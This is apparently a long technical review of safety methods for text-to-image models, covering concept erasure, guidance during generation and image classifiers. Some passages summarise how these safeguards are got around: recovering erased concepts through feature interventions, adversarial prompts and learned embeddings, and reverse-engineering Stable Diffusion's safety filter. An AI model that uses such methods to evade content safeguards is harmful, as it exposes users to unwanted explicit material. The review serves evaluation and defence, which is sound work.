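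In November 2026, Shi and colleagues examined the model's internal activity using sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model, then looked for features that responded to the concept before erasure and less afterwards. While the edited model generated images, they added signals for about 30 of these features without changing the weights or the prompt. As a control, they did the same with random features.

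The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 yielded enough usable images for the test. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if it appeared significantly more often than in the control run and the difference was at least 20 percentage points. They recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 combinations. These included 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters and logos. After MACE had erased nudity, for example, the intervention brought it back in 77% of images, while the random control brought it back in none.

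The type of edit also made a difference. Shi and colleagues recovered 35 of the 54 concepts removed by the five methods that edited only cross-attention, but 5 of the 13 removed by ESD-u, the one method that didn't edit cross-attention. This fits the idea that editing cross-attention mostly unlinks a concept from its name, while editing the other layers does more damage to the concept itself.

The figure of 40 warrants caution for several reasons. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene, which recovered 22 and 37 separately, and counted a success with either one. They call the results exploratory because they had seen some test results before settling the procedure. When they fixed the procedure in advance and tried again to recover cats from a model edited with UCE, cats came back in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with 76% in the main audit. Some images counted as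 recovered also contained cat fur but no cat.

The signals come from the original model, so they may carry part of the concept. A recovery therefore shows that the edited model still responds to the concept, but not that the concept remained in its weights. A failure to recover is just as hard to interpret, because a cruder intervention, which added the average difference in activity without selecting features, did bring back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner.

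On balance, the evidence suggests that methods that edit cross-attention unlink a concept rather than remove it from the weights. How much this matters depends on what users can access. A hosted service that accepts only text gets much of the benefit of erasure even if the concept is still in the weights. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access, though Weng and colleagues call such access "rarely realistic".

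### Damage to other concepts

Stronger erasure does more harm to the model's images of other things. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths and then had each model generate images of ten kinds of ordinary object. At $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and reduced a classifier's accuracy on the objects by 7%. At $\eta = 3$ the figures were 88% and 14%, and at $\eta = 10$ they were 92% and 34%, so raising the strength from 3 to 10 removed only a little more nudity but more than doubled the loss of accuracy.

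Erasing one object with ESD-u also made the other nine harder to recognise. The classifier's average accuracy on them fell from 78.2% to 63.2%, and to 49.4% in the worst case, when ESD-u erased the French horn. Erasure was also sometimes incomplete. After ESD-u erased "church", the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures, because the model had mainly lost details such as crosses.

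UCE caused no such drop. Accuracy on the other nine objects was 79.8%, slightly higher than before erasure. But those objects include golf balls, petrol pumps and a fish, which have little in common. A harder test is whether erasure harms closely related concepts.

Removing a concept with UCE is likely to affect similar concepts, because UCE replaces one matrix with another, and a matrix maps similar vectors to similar outputs. If the vector for "tow truck" is close to the one for "garbage truck", changing the output for one will also change the output for the other unless the developer put it on the list of concepts to preserve.

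Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) found in *Erasing More Than Intended?* that erasure degrades concepts nobody meant to remove, and they built a benchmark, EraseBench, to measure these side effects. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) show the truck example in practice. After several methods had erased "garbage truck", the edited models could no longer draw a tow truck properly. Most of the methods they compared also had trouble with the prompt "A photo of a person" after erasing nudity. That is a serious fault in a general-purpose image model, and it affects people who have never asked for anything forbidden.

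The usual quality scores can miss this damage. Most papers report FID on COCO captions, where lower is better. ESD-u at $\eta = 1$ improved that score from 14.50 to 13.68, even though the same edit made ordinary objects harder to recognise. A score computed over thousands of captions barely reflects the few concepts closest to the erased one, so a developer needs to test those by name.

### Newer methods that resist recovery

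Saha and colleagues designed their method, PARSE, both to protect related concepts and to resist recovery of the erased one. It first searches the text encoder's whole vocabulary for words that push the denoiser in the same direction as the target concept. For each word, it measures the bracketed term from classifier-free guidance, then checks sample images to remove false matches. The matching words form an erase list, and all the others form a retain list.

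PARSE then edits the value vectors, which carry what each word adds to the picture:

$$v' = (I - EE^\top)\,v$$

The columns of $E$ are the directions to erase, and multiplying $v$ by $I - EE^\top$ deletes the part of $v$ that lies along them. Before this step, PARSE removes from $E$ any component that the retained words also use. It then searches for inputs that bring the concept back and adds their directions to $E$ if they don't conflict with the retain list. Indexing the vocabulary takes about five hours on eight GPUs but only has to be done once. Each erasure takes 10.7 minutes on one GPU.

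Every method compared below had erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The middle columns give attack success rates, and FID measures the quality of ordinary images.

| Method | Direct prompts | Learned embedding, full access | Optimised prompts, full access | Optimised prompts, no access | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 65.23% | 84.85% | 82.15% | 89.92% | 14.23 |
| ESD | 4.23% | 86.14% | 44.21% | 36.49% | 14.95 |
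| UCE | 23.41% | 71.23% | 70.86% | 34.19% | 14.55 |
| RACE | 4.15% | 84.01% | 32.17% | 11.42% | 20.38 |
| STEREO | 2.15% | 5.43% | 5.41% | 3.11% | 16.71 |
| PARSE | 2.09% | 3.41% | 5.41% | 2.70% | 14.24 |

ESD offered no protection against a learned embedding. RACE and STEREO, which use hostile inputs during erasure, made the model more robust, though RACE did little against learned embeddings. Both also lowered image quality. PARSE matched or beat STEREO on every reported measure and left FID almost unchanged.

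The 3.41% for embeddings may make PARSE look more robust than it is, because PARSE searches for inputs that revive the concept by learning embeddings, and the attack does much the same. Without that search, the figure was 24.00%. All the attacks in the table also work through the text input, whereas the latents in M-ErasureBench bypass it. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that searching single vocabulary items can limit how well PARSE handles multi-word and context-dependent concepts, which include much compositional harm.

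*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) changes the training target instead. ESD starts from the prediction for an empty prompt, which doesn't specify what the model should draw in place of the forbidden content. The paper's method, PAIR, generates unsafe images and uses an editing model to make a safe version of each, for instance by putting clothes on a nude figure. The safe version then replaces the empty prompt in ESD's formula. PAIR trains adapters with 0.05% as many parameters as the full model.

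On direct prompts, PAIR produced nudity 2.67% of the time, compared with 8.00% for ESD and 51.00% for the unedited model. Human judges who compared results from four methods preferred PAIR's 49.2% of the time. PAIR's results against attacks were mixed. It let through 7.50% of the prompts in the MMA collection, compared with 40.60% for RECE, an older method. But RECE did better on two other attacks, letting through 3.16% and 8.42% compared with PAIR's 7.37% and 20.00%.

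Saha and colleagues also used one of those attacks, Ring-A-Bell, as their attack without access to the weights. It succeeded against ESD 36.49% of the time in their tests and 67.37% of the time in Kim and colleagues' tests. A method's rank within one paper is therefore more informative than its score, though even the rank comes from researchers promoting their own method.

### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to newer models

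Nearly all of these figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Newer models have a different structure. FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, uses a transformer in which words and image regions pass through attention together. It also generates images by flow matching, so it predicts a velocity from noise towards the finished picture instead of predicting the noise itself.

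*Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, July 2026) applied the older methods to FLUX.1-dev. On I2P prompts, a detector found nudity in 56.3% of images without erasure, 53.8% with UCE and 59.4% with ESD. On prompts designed to get past filters, the rates were 81.5% without erasure, 75.0% with UCE and 81.0% with ESD. UCE lowered both rates a little, while ESD raised the first and barely changed the second. EraseAnything, a method designed for this type of model, lowered the I2P rate only to 54.9%.

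Azam and colleagues tested erasure on FLUX.1-dev with an added adapter trained to produce explicit images, so their results don't show how well erasure works on the model as released. The experiment can't separate the effect of the unfamiliar architecture from that of the adapter, which supplied the content the methods were meant to remove. It is still a realistic test for open-weight models, since users can download such adapters.

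A vision-language model judged only 8.1% of the unedited I2P images unsafe, while the nudity detector flagged 56.3%. Because these rates differ so much, the detector's three-point rise after ESD is weak evidence that erasure backfires, although the vision-language model's rate also rose, to 9.0% after UCE and 9.8% after ESD. The evidence is stronger that neither method came close to the large reductions reported for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

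It is unclear whether the newer erasure methods would do better on such a model. Kim and colleagues extended their tests of PAIR to FLUX.1-dev, but Saha and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Shi and colleagues tried their audit on a FLUX model from which one dog breed had been erased. The breed reappeared in 11 of 48 images with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference too small to be conclusive. Other researchers are designing erasure methods specifically for flow matching. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), for example, treats erasure as maximising a reward.

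Autoregressive generators, such as the one in GPT-4o, differ even more from Stable Diffusion. MACE can't run on them because it depends on a diffusion model's denoising schedule. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, UCE can still run on them because it only needs matrices to edit and has no training loop tied to denoising.

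## Steering the image while it is being made

Safety guidance acts on each image individually as it is generated, unlike concept erasure. The simplest methods reuse the directions that classifier-free guidance provides.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt describes what the picture should not show. The system puts it where classifier-free guidance normally uses the empty prompt:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, n) + s\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, n)\,]$$

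Here $n$ is the negative prompt. In the earlier example, one number in the grid was 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with one, and a guidance strength of 7.5 gave 0.95. If the prediction for the negative prompt is 0.28, the result is 0.28 + 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.43. Guidance changes the image less wherever the prompt and the negative prompt shift the prediction in the same direction.

Putting a safety list in the negative prompt adds almost no computing time, because the denoiser still makes two predictions per round. But the negative prompt acts on the whole picture, even if nothing in it is objectionable. Users also write their own negative prompts, for example to avoid blurry hands, and they can't do that if the provider fills the slot with a safety list.

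### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep the empty prompt and add a third prediction. It uses a text $S$ that lists 20 kinds of unwanted content, including hate, nudity, blood and theft. The push towards that content is $\epsilon(z_t, S) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)$, just as the push towards the user's request is $\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)$. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) subtracts a weighted version of the first from the second:

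$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\,\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) - \mu\,(\epsilon(z_t, S) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing))\,\big]$$

The weight $\mu$ lets SLD act on some parts of the picture and leave others alone. Each number in the grid has its own:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, S)|) & \text{if } \epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

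(The original paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes a cap, and Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, write the formula with "min".)

With a scale $s_S$ of 1,000 and a threshold $\lambda$ of 0.01, suppose the prediction for the unsafe text is 0.35. The difference is 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, which is below the threshold. Multiplying the size of this difference by the scale gives 50, and the cap reduces it to 1, so $\mu$ is 1. The result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.15) = −0.175, so this number now moves away from the unsafe content. If the unsafe prediction is 0.10 instead, the difference is above the threshold, so $\mu$ is 0 and the result stays at 0.95.

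At that scale, any difference larger than 0.001 reaches the cap, so the weight works almost like a switch. The threshold matters more, because raising it makes the guidance act on more of the picture. Schramowski and colleagues recommend thresholds between 0 and 0.03.

The warm-up setting delays the guidance for some rounds so that the composition can form first. A longer warm-up keeps the picture closer to the original, but harmful content may already be part of the composition when guidance begins. SLD therefore also has a setting for momentum, which starts accumulating during the warm-up and strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction.

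The table shows the four recommended settings. The share of inappropriate images comes from Schramowski and colleagues' test on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column is from Yu and Moon, who used LPIPS, a score of visual difference that is 0 for identical images, to measure how much each setting changed the picture.

| Setting | Warm-up rounds | Scale | Threshold | Inappropriate images | Change to picture |
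|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | 39% | – |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% | 0.45 |
| SLD Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 0.17 |
| SLD Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 0.34 |
| SLD Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 0.45 |
| SLD Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% | 0.56 |

A negative prompt changed pictures as much as SLD Strong did but left more inappropriate images. The 9% of SLD Max images flagged as inappropriate may be mostly false alarms, since Schramowski and colleagues estimated that their detectors' false-positive rate was about the same. For a prompt that leads to nudity, SLD Medium might produce a bikini, and the stronger settings something closer to a dress.

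About 63% of users in the paper's study judged SLD's images to be at least as good as the unguided ones. The paper takes this as a slight preference for SLD, but the figure includes ties, so users could equally have slightly preferred the unguided images.

Yu and Moon point out that the formula, oddly, gives the guidance more weight as the request and the unsafe text diverge. If the request's prediction is 0.10 and the unsafe one is 0.35, the guidance acts at full strength even though the request already pushes the image the other way. Their own method, SP-Guard, spends the first 10 rounds measuring how closely the request's push matches that of the unsafe text, then sets the strength to match. It acts only on the tenth of the grid that the unsafe text affects most. SP-Guard's unsafe rate on I2P was 11.2%, compared with 10.0% for SLD Max, but it changed the pictures much less, with a score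 of 0.39.

### Changing the prompt's vectors instead

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, steer through the prompt's vectors. The provider lists phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "pornography" for nudity, and their vectors span an unsafe subspace. SAFREE then removes each word of the prompt in turn and measures how far the average of the remaining vectors lies from that subspace. If leaving out a word increases the distance to more than 1% above the average for the other words, SAFREE treats the word as a trigger and replaces its vector:

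$$v' = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,v$$

The factor $I - P_C$ removes the part of the vector in the unsafe subspace, much as PARSE does when it edits a model. $P_I$ then projects the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's averages, so it still fits the rest of the request.

SAFREE uses the filtered vectors for only some of the rounds, and for more rounds when the filtering has changed the prompt more. The number varies little, because the published formula always puts the cut-off between round 5 and round 9. A final step compares the picture's features under the original and filtered prompts and weakens some of the coarse features that the filtering has strengthened.

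Neither SLD nor SAFREE looks at what the picture is turning into. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do this with an ordinary image classifier. Classifiers work badly on half-formed images, so Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG) first estimates the finished one. Rearranging the formula for adding noise gives

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon(z_t, c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

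The classifier gives this estimate a safety score $g$. STG then works out which small change to the prompt's vectors would raise the score fastest, and makes it:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat z_0)$$

The step size $\rho$ sets the strength of each update. For nudity, $g$ is the negative of a nudity detector's confidence. For violence, $g$ decreases as the picture more closely matches a description of violence. STG can skip the update when the estimate already looks safe, which saves time.

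Na and colleagues also tried changing the latent directly. In a toy problem with a known correct answer, an imperfect safety score caused larger errors with that approach than with STG. STG, which changes the vectors instead, keeps the picture closer to something the model would produce anyway.

### Running time and disputed results

SLD needs a text list and a third prediction in every round, so it should take about 50% longer than ordinary generation. SAFREE needs a list and some extra processing of the picture's features. STG needs a classifier for each kind of harm and has to trace the effect of the prompt's vectors through the denoiser and the classifier, which takes a lot of memory.

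The table gives Na and colleagues' timings for a batch of four images. It also compares three sets of results on nudity prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, from Na and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues, and *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026). Lower percentages are better.

| Method | Time | Memory | Nudity: Na and colleagues | Nudity: Yoon and colleagues | Nudity: Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
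| No guidance | 15.8 s | 8.2 GB | 92% | 83.1% | 79.7% |
| SLD | 22.7 s | 13.5 GB | 24% | 57.0% | 64.6% |
| SAFREE | 23.2 s | 13.6 GB | 64% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| STG | 23.9–50.8 s | 45.4 GB | 8–21% | – | 45.6% |

SLD slows generation by 44% and SAFREE by 47%, and Yoon and colleagues' timings agree closely. STG takes 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as unguided generation, depending on its settings. Lower numerical precision halved STG's memory use and cut its time to 14.0–35.0 seconds, though it would presumably have sped up the unguided model too.

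The three papers rank the methods differently on safety. SLD clearly beats SAFREE in one and clearly loses to it in the other two. Different settings and detectors may explain much of this disagreement, but each paper also found its own method at least as good as the other guidance methods it tested. The timings are better established than the safety rates until someone outside these groups runs the comparison.

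### DALL·E 3's second attempt

OpenAI used a different arrangement for DALL·E 3. The system generates the first picture normally, and then an image classifier trained to detect sexual content checks it. If the classifier doesn't flag the picture, this safeguard does nothing more.

If the classifier fires, the system submits the prompt again with a special flag. The flag makes the generation process use the same classifier as a guide, steering the second attempt away from images that might have triggered it. This is classifier guidance, the older technique that classifier-free guidance largely replaced. In principle it adds one term to the usual update:

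$$\nabla_{z_t} \log p(z_t \mid c, \text{safe}) = \nabla_{z_t} \log p(z_t \mid c) + \nabla_{z_t} \log p(\text{safe} \mid z_t, c)$$

The first term on the right makes the image more likely given the prompt, and the second makes the classifier more likely to label it safe. OpenAI's system card does not give the details of the company's version, such as how the classifier handles unfinished images.

The arrangement adds little generation time if the classifier seldom flags a picture. If it flags 1 picture in 100 and a steered attempt takes twice as long as a normal one, average generation time rises by only 2%, compared with about 44% for SLD. Pictures that pass the first check are also left unchanged.

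OpenAI built this for people who hadn't asked for anything sexual, like the user whose picnic scene came out suggestive. At launch, 0.7% of the adversarial prompts chosen to bring out such accidents still led DALL·E 3 to produce unintended or borderline sexual images. That figure dates from October 2023 and describes a diffusion model, whereas OpenAI's 2025 image generator was autoregressive. The card gives no rate for the early version, and DALL·E 3 gained other safeguards before launch, so readers can't tell how much of the result came from the second attempt.

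### Why one direction for "unsafe" fits badly

SLD's standard list combines self-harm, pornography and theft in one text. This works well only if they share something that a single direction can capture. Park and colleagues tested this assumption on the vectors from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, using 30 terms for each of seven categories of harm.

They first measured how much the categories overlap in the text encoder, on a scale where 1 means that two categories vary along exactly the same directions. The average overlap was 0.028 for pairs of harmful categories, 0.021 for unrelated harmless topics, and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. Harmful categories such as violence and hate therefore overlap, on average, only slightly more than unrelated harmless topics do.

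A narrow safeguard misses some kinds of harm, but one that covers all of them has to remove many directions. Park and colleagues estimated the number with a measure called effective rank, which was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all 210 terms together. Removing that many directions damages nearby harmless meanings, which distorts pictures of subjects such as operating theatres. A simple classifier trained to separate harmful terms from ordinary ones caught 94.5% of the harmful terms and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the ordinary ones, but it also flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from areas such as surgery, boxing and military history.

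This analysis applies most directly to SAFREE, which works on the same vectors. Park and colleagues argue that SLD relies on the same assumption, but they did not examine the denoiser's internal signals.

Their remedy, CALM, pairs each harmful phrase with a harmless neighbour. If the prompt isn't closer to the harmful side in any category, CALM leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it selects at most three categories and moves only the vectors of the offending words, just far enough to reach the harmless side. It also corrects the denoiser's predictions in a similar way during the first 30% of the rounds.

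With CALM, the attack success rate on the nudity prompts from the table above was 7.6%, and images from ordinary captions lost almost no quality. CALM slowed generation by 39%. On FLUX.1, a newer model, it lowered the attack success rate only from 73.4% to 43.0%, though SLD and SAFREE did worse.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Directions for different harms can also work against each other. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (*When Safety Collides*, 2026) ran 500 sexual prompts and 500 violent ones through Stable Diffusion 1.5, using SLD with keywords for different categories. The table shows the share of harmful images.

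| Keywords used | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

SLD removed nearly all the sexual images when given the right keywords, but it let through about 15 times as many with the full list, which a provider would naturally choose for the widest protection. Arrows that point in different directions partly cancel when added, and Xiang and colleagues found that little of the "sexual" direction remained in the combined arrow.

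The full list did much less damage on violent prompts. It also did better on sexual content in Schramowski and colleagues' original test, where SLD Max cut the share of inappropriate images from 35% to 6%. The prompts in that test were often less explicit, and nudity counted only when genitals were visible.

Xiang and colleagues also conclude that the wrong keywords can make results worse, because "hate" raised the sexual rate from 67.2% to 72.4%. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for dilution. The supplement to *When Safety Collides* reports a similar rise with SAFREE, but on Stable Diffusion 3 the rate barely changed, from 51.0% to 50.2%. The dilution appeared in all three tests, including the one on Stable Diffusion 3, where the full list left 18.2% of images harmful, compared with 7.8% for the sexual keywords alone.

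To avoid the conflict, Xiang and colleagues compare the request's push with each category's push in every round and apply SLD only for the best match, which can change as the picture develops. This cut SLD's harmful rate from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, a set of harmful prompts originally written for video models, and from 12.7% to 10.2% on I2P. Having GPT-4o choose the category once at the start lowered the rate on T2VSafetyBench to 12.3%, but on another collection it raised the rate from 15.7% with ordinary SLD to 20.1%.

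The method needs a separate prediction for every category in every round, so with seven categories the time per image rose from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. Xiang and colleagues achieved a good part of the same gain with much less computation by replacing the keywords in ordinary SLD with synonyms, which lowered its rate on T2VSafetyBench from 25.2% to 14.8%. A provider that uses SLD should probably try different wordings of its keyword list before adding the separate predictions.

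Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, split categories further, for instance sexual content into nudity, sexual acts and suggestive poses. Their method finds the part of the picture where each one is appearing and steers only that part towards a harmless alternative, such as a clothed person. They also warn that the usual detectors can count a picture as safe when strong guidance has reduced it to meaningless noise. A low rate of harmful images therefore means little without a check that the images still show what the user asked for.

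### An image instead of a refusal

Like prompt rewriting, safety guidance gives a user whose harmless request it misjudges an altered image instead of a refusal.

Steering matters most when the problem comes from the model rather than the prompt. Schramowski and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for images of "Japanese body" and the equivalent for 49 other countries. More than 75% of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across all 50 countries. A prompt filter could prevent this only by refusing an ordinary phrase about a nationality. With SLD Strong, the figures fell to 12.0% for Japan and 9.25% overall, and users still got a picture.

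As with rewriting, the user may not notice what guidance changes. For example, it may remove the blood from a medical illustrator's picture of an operation. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses SLD to state openly what it suppresses.

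## Checking the finished image

The first widely used classifier for generated images compared each finished picture with a fixed list of concepts. Later classifiers learned from labelled examples, and the newest take a written policy as input and apply it to the picture.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stable Diffusion came with a filter built on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images. One network turns pictures into vectors and the other does the same for text, and a picture and its caption get similar vectors. A nude picture therefore gets a vector close to the one for the word "nudity", even though no one trained a nudity detector.

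Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code how the filter uses these vectors. It computes the vector $e$ of the finished picture, compares it with 17 stored concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, and blacks out the picture if

$$\cos(e, c_i) > \tau_i - \delta \quad \text{for any } i.$$

Each concept has its own threshold $\tau_i$, and $\delta$ is normally 0. Three more stored vectors represent depictions of children. If the image is close to one of these, $\delta$ becomes positive and the filter blocks the image at a lower similarity.

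The developers published the vectors but not the words behind them, saying this would limit users' exposure to explicit content. So a company building on Stable Diffusion couldn't tell what the filter covered. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and the filter ignored violence and gore. It ignored them even in pictures of children, because the stricter setting only lowers the thresholds for the sexual concepts.

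The filter was also unreliable on sexual content. Rando and colleagues, with no inside knowledge of the forbidden concepts, found an explicit prompt whose images passed about half the time. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP placed pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts, an association nobody had chosen or tested for.

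### Classifiers trained on examples

A trained classifier learns from pictures that people or other programs have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Many still start from CLIP's vector. The simplest design, called a linear probe, computes a score

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot e + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The safety checker takes its directions from words, whereas the probe learns $w$ from pictures, so it can pick up features that no single word describes.

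In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested five conventional classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's filter, and three vision-language models, which take an image and text together. They used about 10,000 images, half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They scored each classifier by F1, which is high only when both recall and precision (the share of flagged images that are violating) are high. The average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. GPT-4V, the best model in the test, still missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos.

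Two of the conventional classifiers, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, were trained only on real-world images and did worse on generated ones. Painterly styles and grids of several pictures caused errors. These errors also affect research on other safeguards, because many papers on concept erasure and safety guidance use NudeNet to count the remaining unsafe images.

Some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion. Qu and colleagues labelled the images themselves, and their agreement with one another was only 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

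Trained classifiers are still in wide use. OpenAI offers developers a free one that accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026).

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released another classifier, for child sexual abuse material, along with a model card. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) say that publishing such evaluation details is rare in a field that has depended on a few opaque classifiers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on pictures uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find about as many abusive ones. OpenAI's other estimate, that an image flagged by the new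 classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool, follows from the first, since 1 ÷ 0.52 is about 1.9. Reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

### DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual images

DALL·E 3's classifier is an older example, but OpenAI published the effect of each step in building it. The classifier is a frozen CLIP image encoder followed by a small scoring model. "Frozen" means that training adjusted only the scoring model's weights. CLIP already represents most of what a picture shows, so the scoring model has much less to learn than a classifier trained from scratch.

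Most of the work went into the training data. OpenAI replaced the faulty labels that came from a text filter, then added more of the cleaned data.

The next problem was pictures in which only a small area was offensive, because a small area has little influence on the single vector that summarises the whole picture. OpenAI took 100,000 sexual and 100,000 harmless images that an earlier version of the classifier had scored clearly one way or the other. It replaced a random region covering 20% of each harmless image with a sexual image. A classifier trained on these alone could have learned to detect pasted rectangles instead of nudity, so OpenAI also made copies with a second harmless image in the same region.

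The classifier had been checking only the central square of each image, which leaves out the ends of a wide or tall image. In the last change, OpenAI had it score three overlapping squares and keep the highest score.

Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The first two columns of figures come from the same general test set.

| Version | Harmless images flagged | Sexual images caught | Caught among early users' images | Caught among 64 hard images |
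|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 22.3% | 88.9% | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 16.9% | 87.6% | 83.0% | 10.9% |
| Cleaned labels | 9.6% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 37.5% |
| More cleaned data | 10.6% | 88.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Pasted regions | 10.4% | 88.1% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
| Three squares | 10.4% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 78.1% |

On the general test set, the false-positive rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4% while recall stayed at about 88%. Of the 64 hard images, many of which had small offensive areas, the classifier caught 50, up from 1. Cleaning the labels accounted for 17 of the extra catches, more than either of the two changes that targeted small or off-centre areas, the pasted regions (10) and the three squares (9). With only 64 images, the final recall of 78.1% could easily be off by 10 percentage points either way.

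The 10.4% false-positive rate in the last row is a little suspicious because it matches the row above. Keeping the highest of three scores can only add flags, so the rate should have risen unless the test images were square or OpenAI carried the earlier figure over. The 10.4% also can't be taken as the share of ordinary pictures that DALL·E 3 blocked, because the system card doesn't specify how borderline the harmless test images were.

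### Models that apply a written policy

A trained classifier has its policy built into its labels. If a provider decides to allow nudity in medical illustrations, it has to relabel the data and train again. A vision-language model can take the policy as text along with the picture, so in principle the provider only has to edit that text.

Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built *LlavaGuard*, one of the first open models of this kind. Its default policy has nine categories, each with a list of things an image should not show and a list of things it can. A provider changes the policy by moving an item from one list to the other or by permitting a whole category. The model outputs a rating (safe or unsafe), a category, and a written reason.

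On 824 test images, the larger version of LlavaGuard caught 91.4% of the unsafe images, and 88.0% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o caught 56.0%. OpenAI's free moderation model caught 45.2%, but it couldn't take the policy as input, so it applied different rules. LlavaGuard also had an advantage because it was trained on images from the same collection as the test images, labelled by the same people.

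To test whether the models followed policy changes, Helff and colleagues took unsafe images and declared the violated category permitted, so that "safe" became the right answer. A model can therefore score well by calling everything safe. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe images but got a policy score of 66.9, while ImageGuard, which caught 83.3%, scored 27.0.

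*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper from Google, describes a model with 4 billion parameters that takes a picture and one policy and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the picture breaks it. The developer doesn't have to accept that word as the verdict. The model assigns a log-likelihood $LL$ to each answer, which gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

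The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the score separates the two answers, and $\alpha$ pulls uncertain scores towards one half. With $T = 1$, a "Yes" probability of 0.6 and a "No" probability of 0.2 give 0.75 when $\alpha$ is 0, and 0.70 when it is 0.1. A provider can set its own threshold on the score, which a yes-or-no answer would not allow.

Google compared the models on about 500 generated images per policy. For violence, ShieldGemma 2 had 90.4% recall and 80.3% precision. GPT-4o mini flagged every violent image but had only 40.2% precision. Since 32% of the images were violent, these figures imply false-positive rates of about 10% for ShieldGemma 2 and 70% for GPT-4o mini. LlavaGuard did about as badly as GPT-4o mini under Google's policy. ShieldGemma 2's F1 for sexual content fell from 88.6% on Google's own images to 64.2% on UnsafeBench images that Google had relabelled to match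 its policy.

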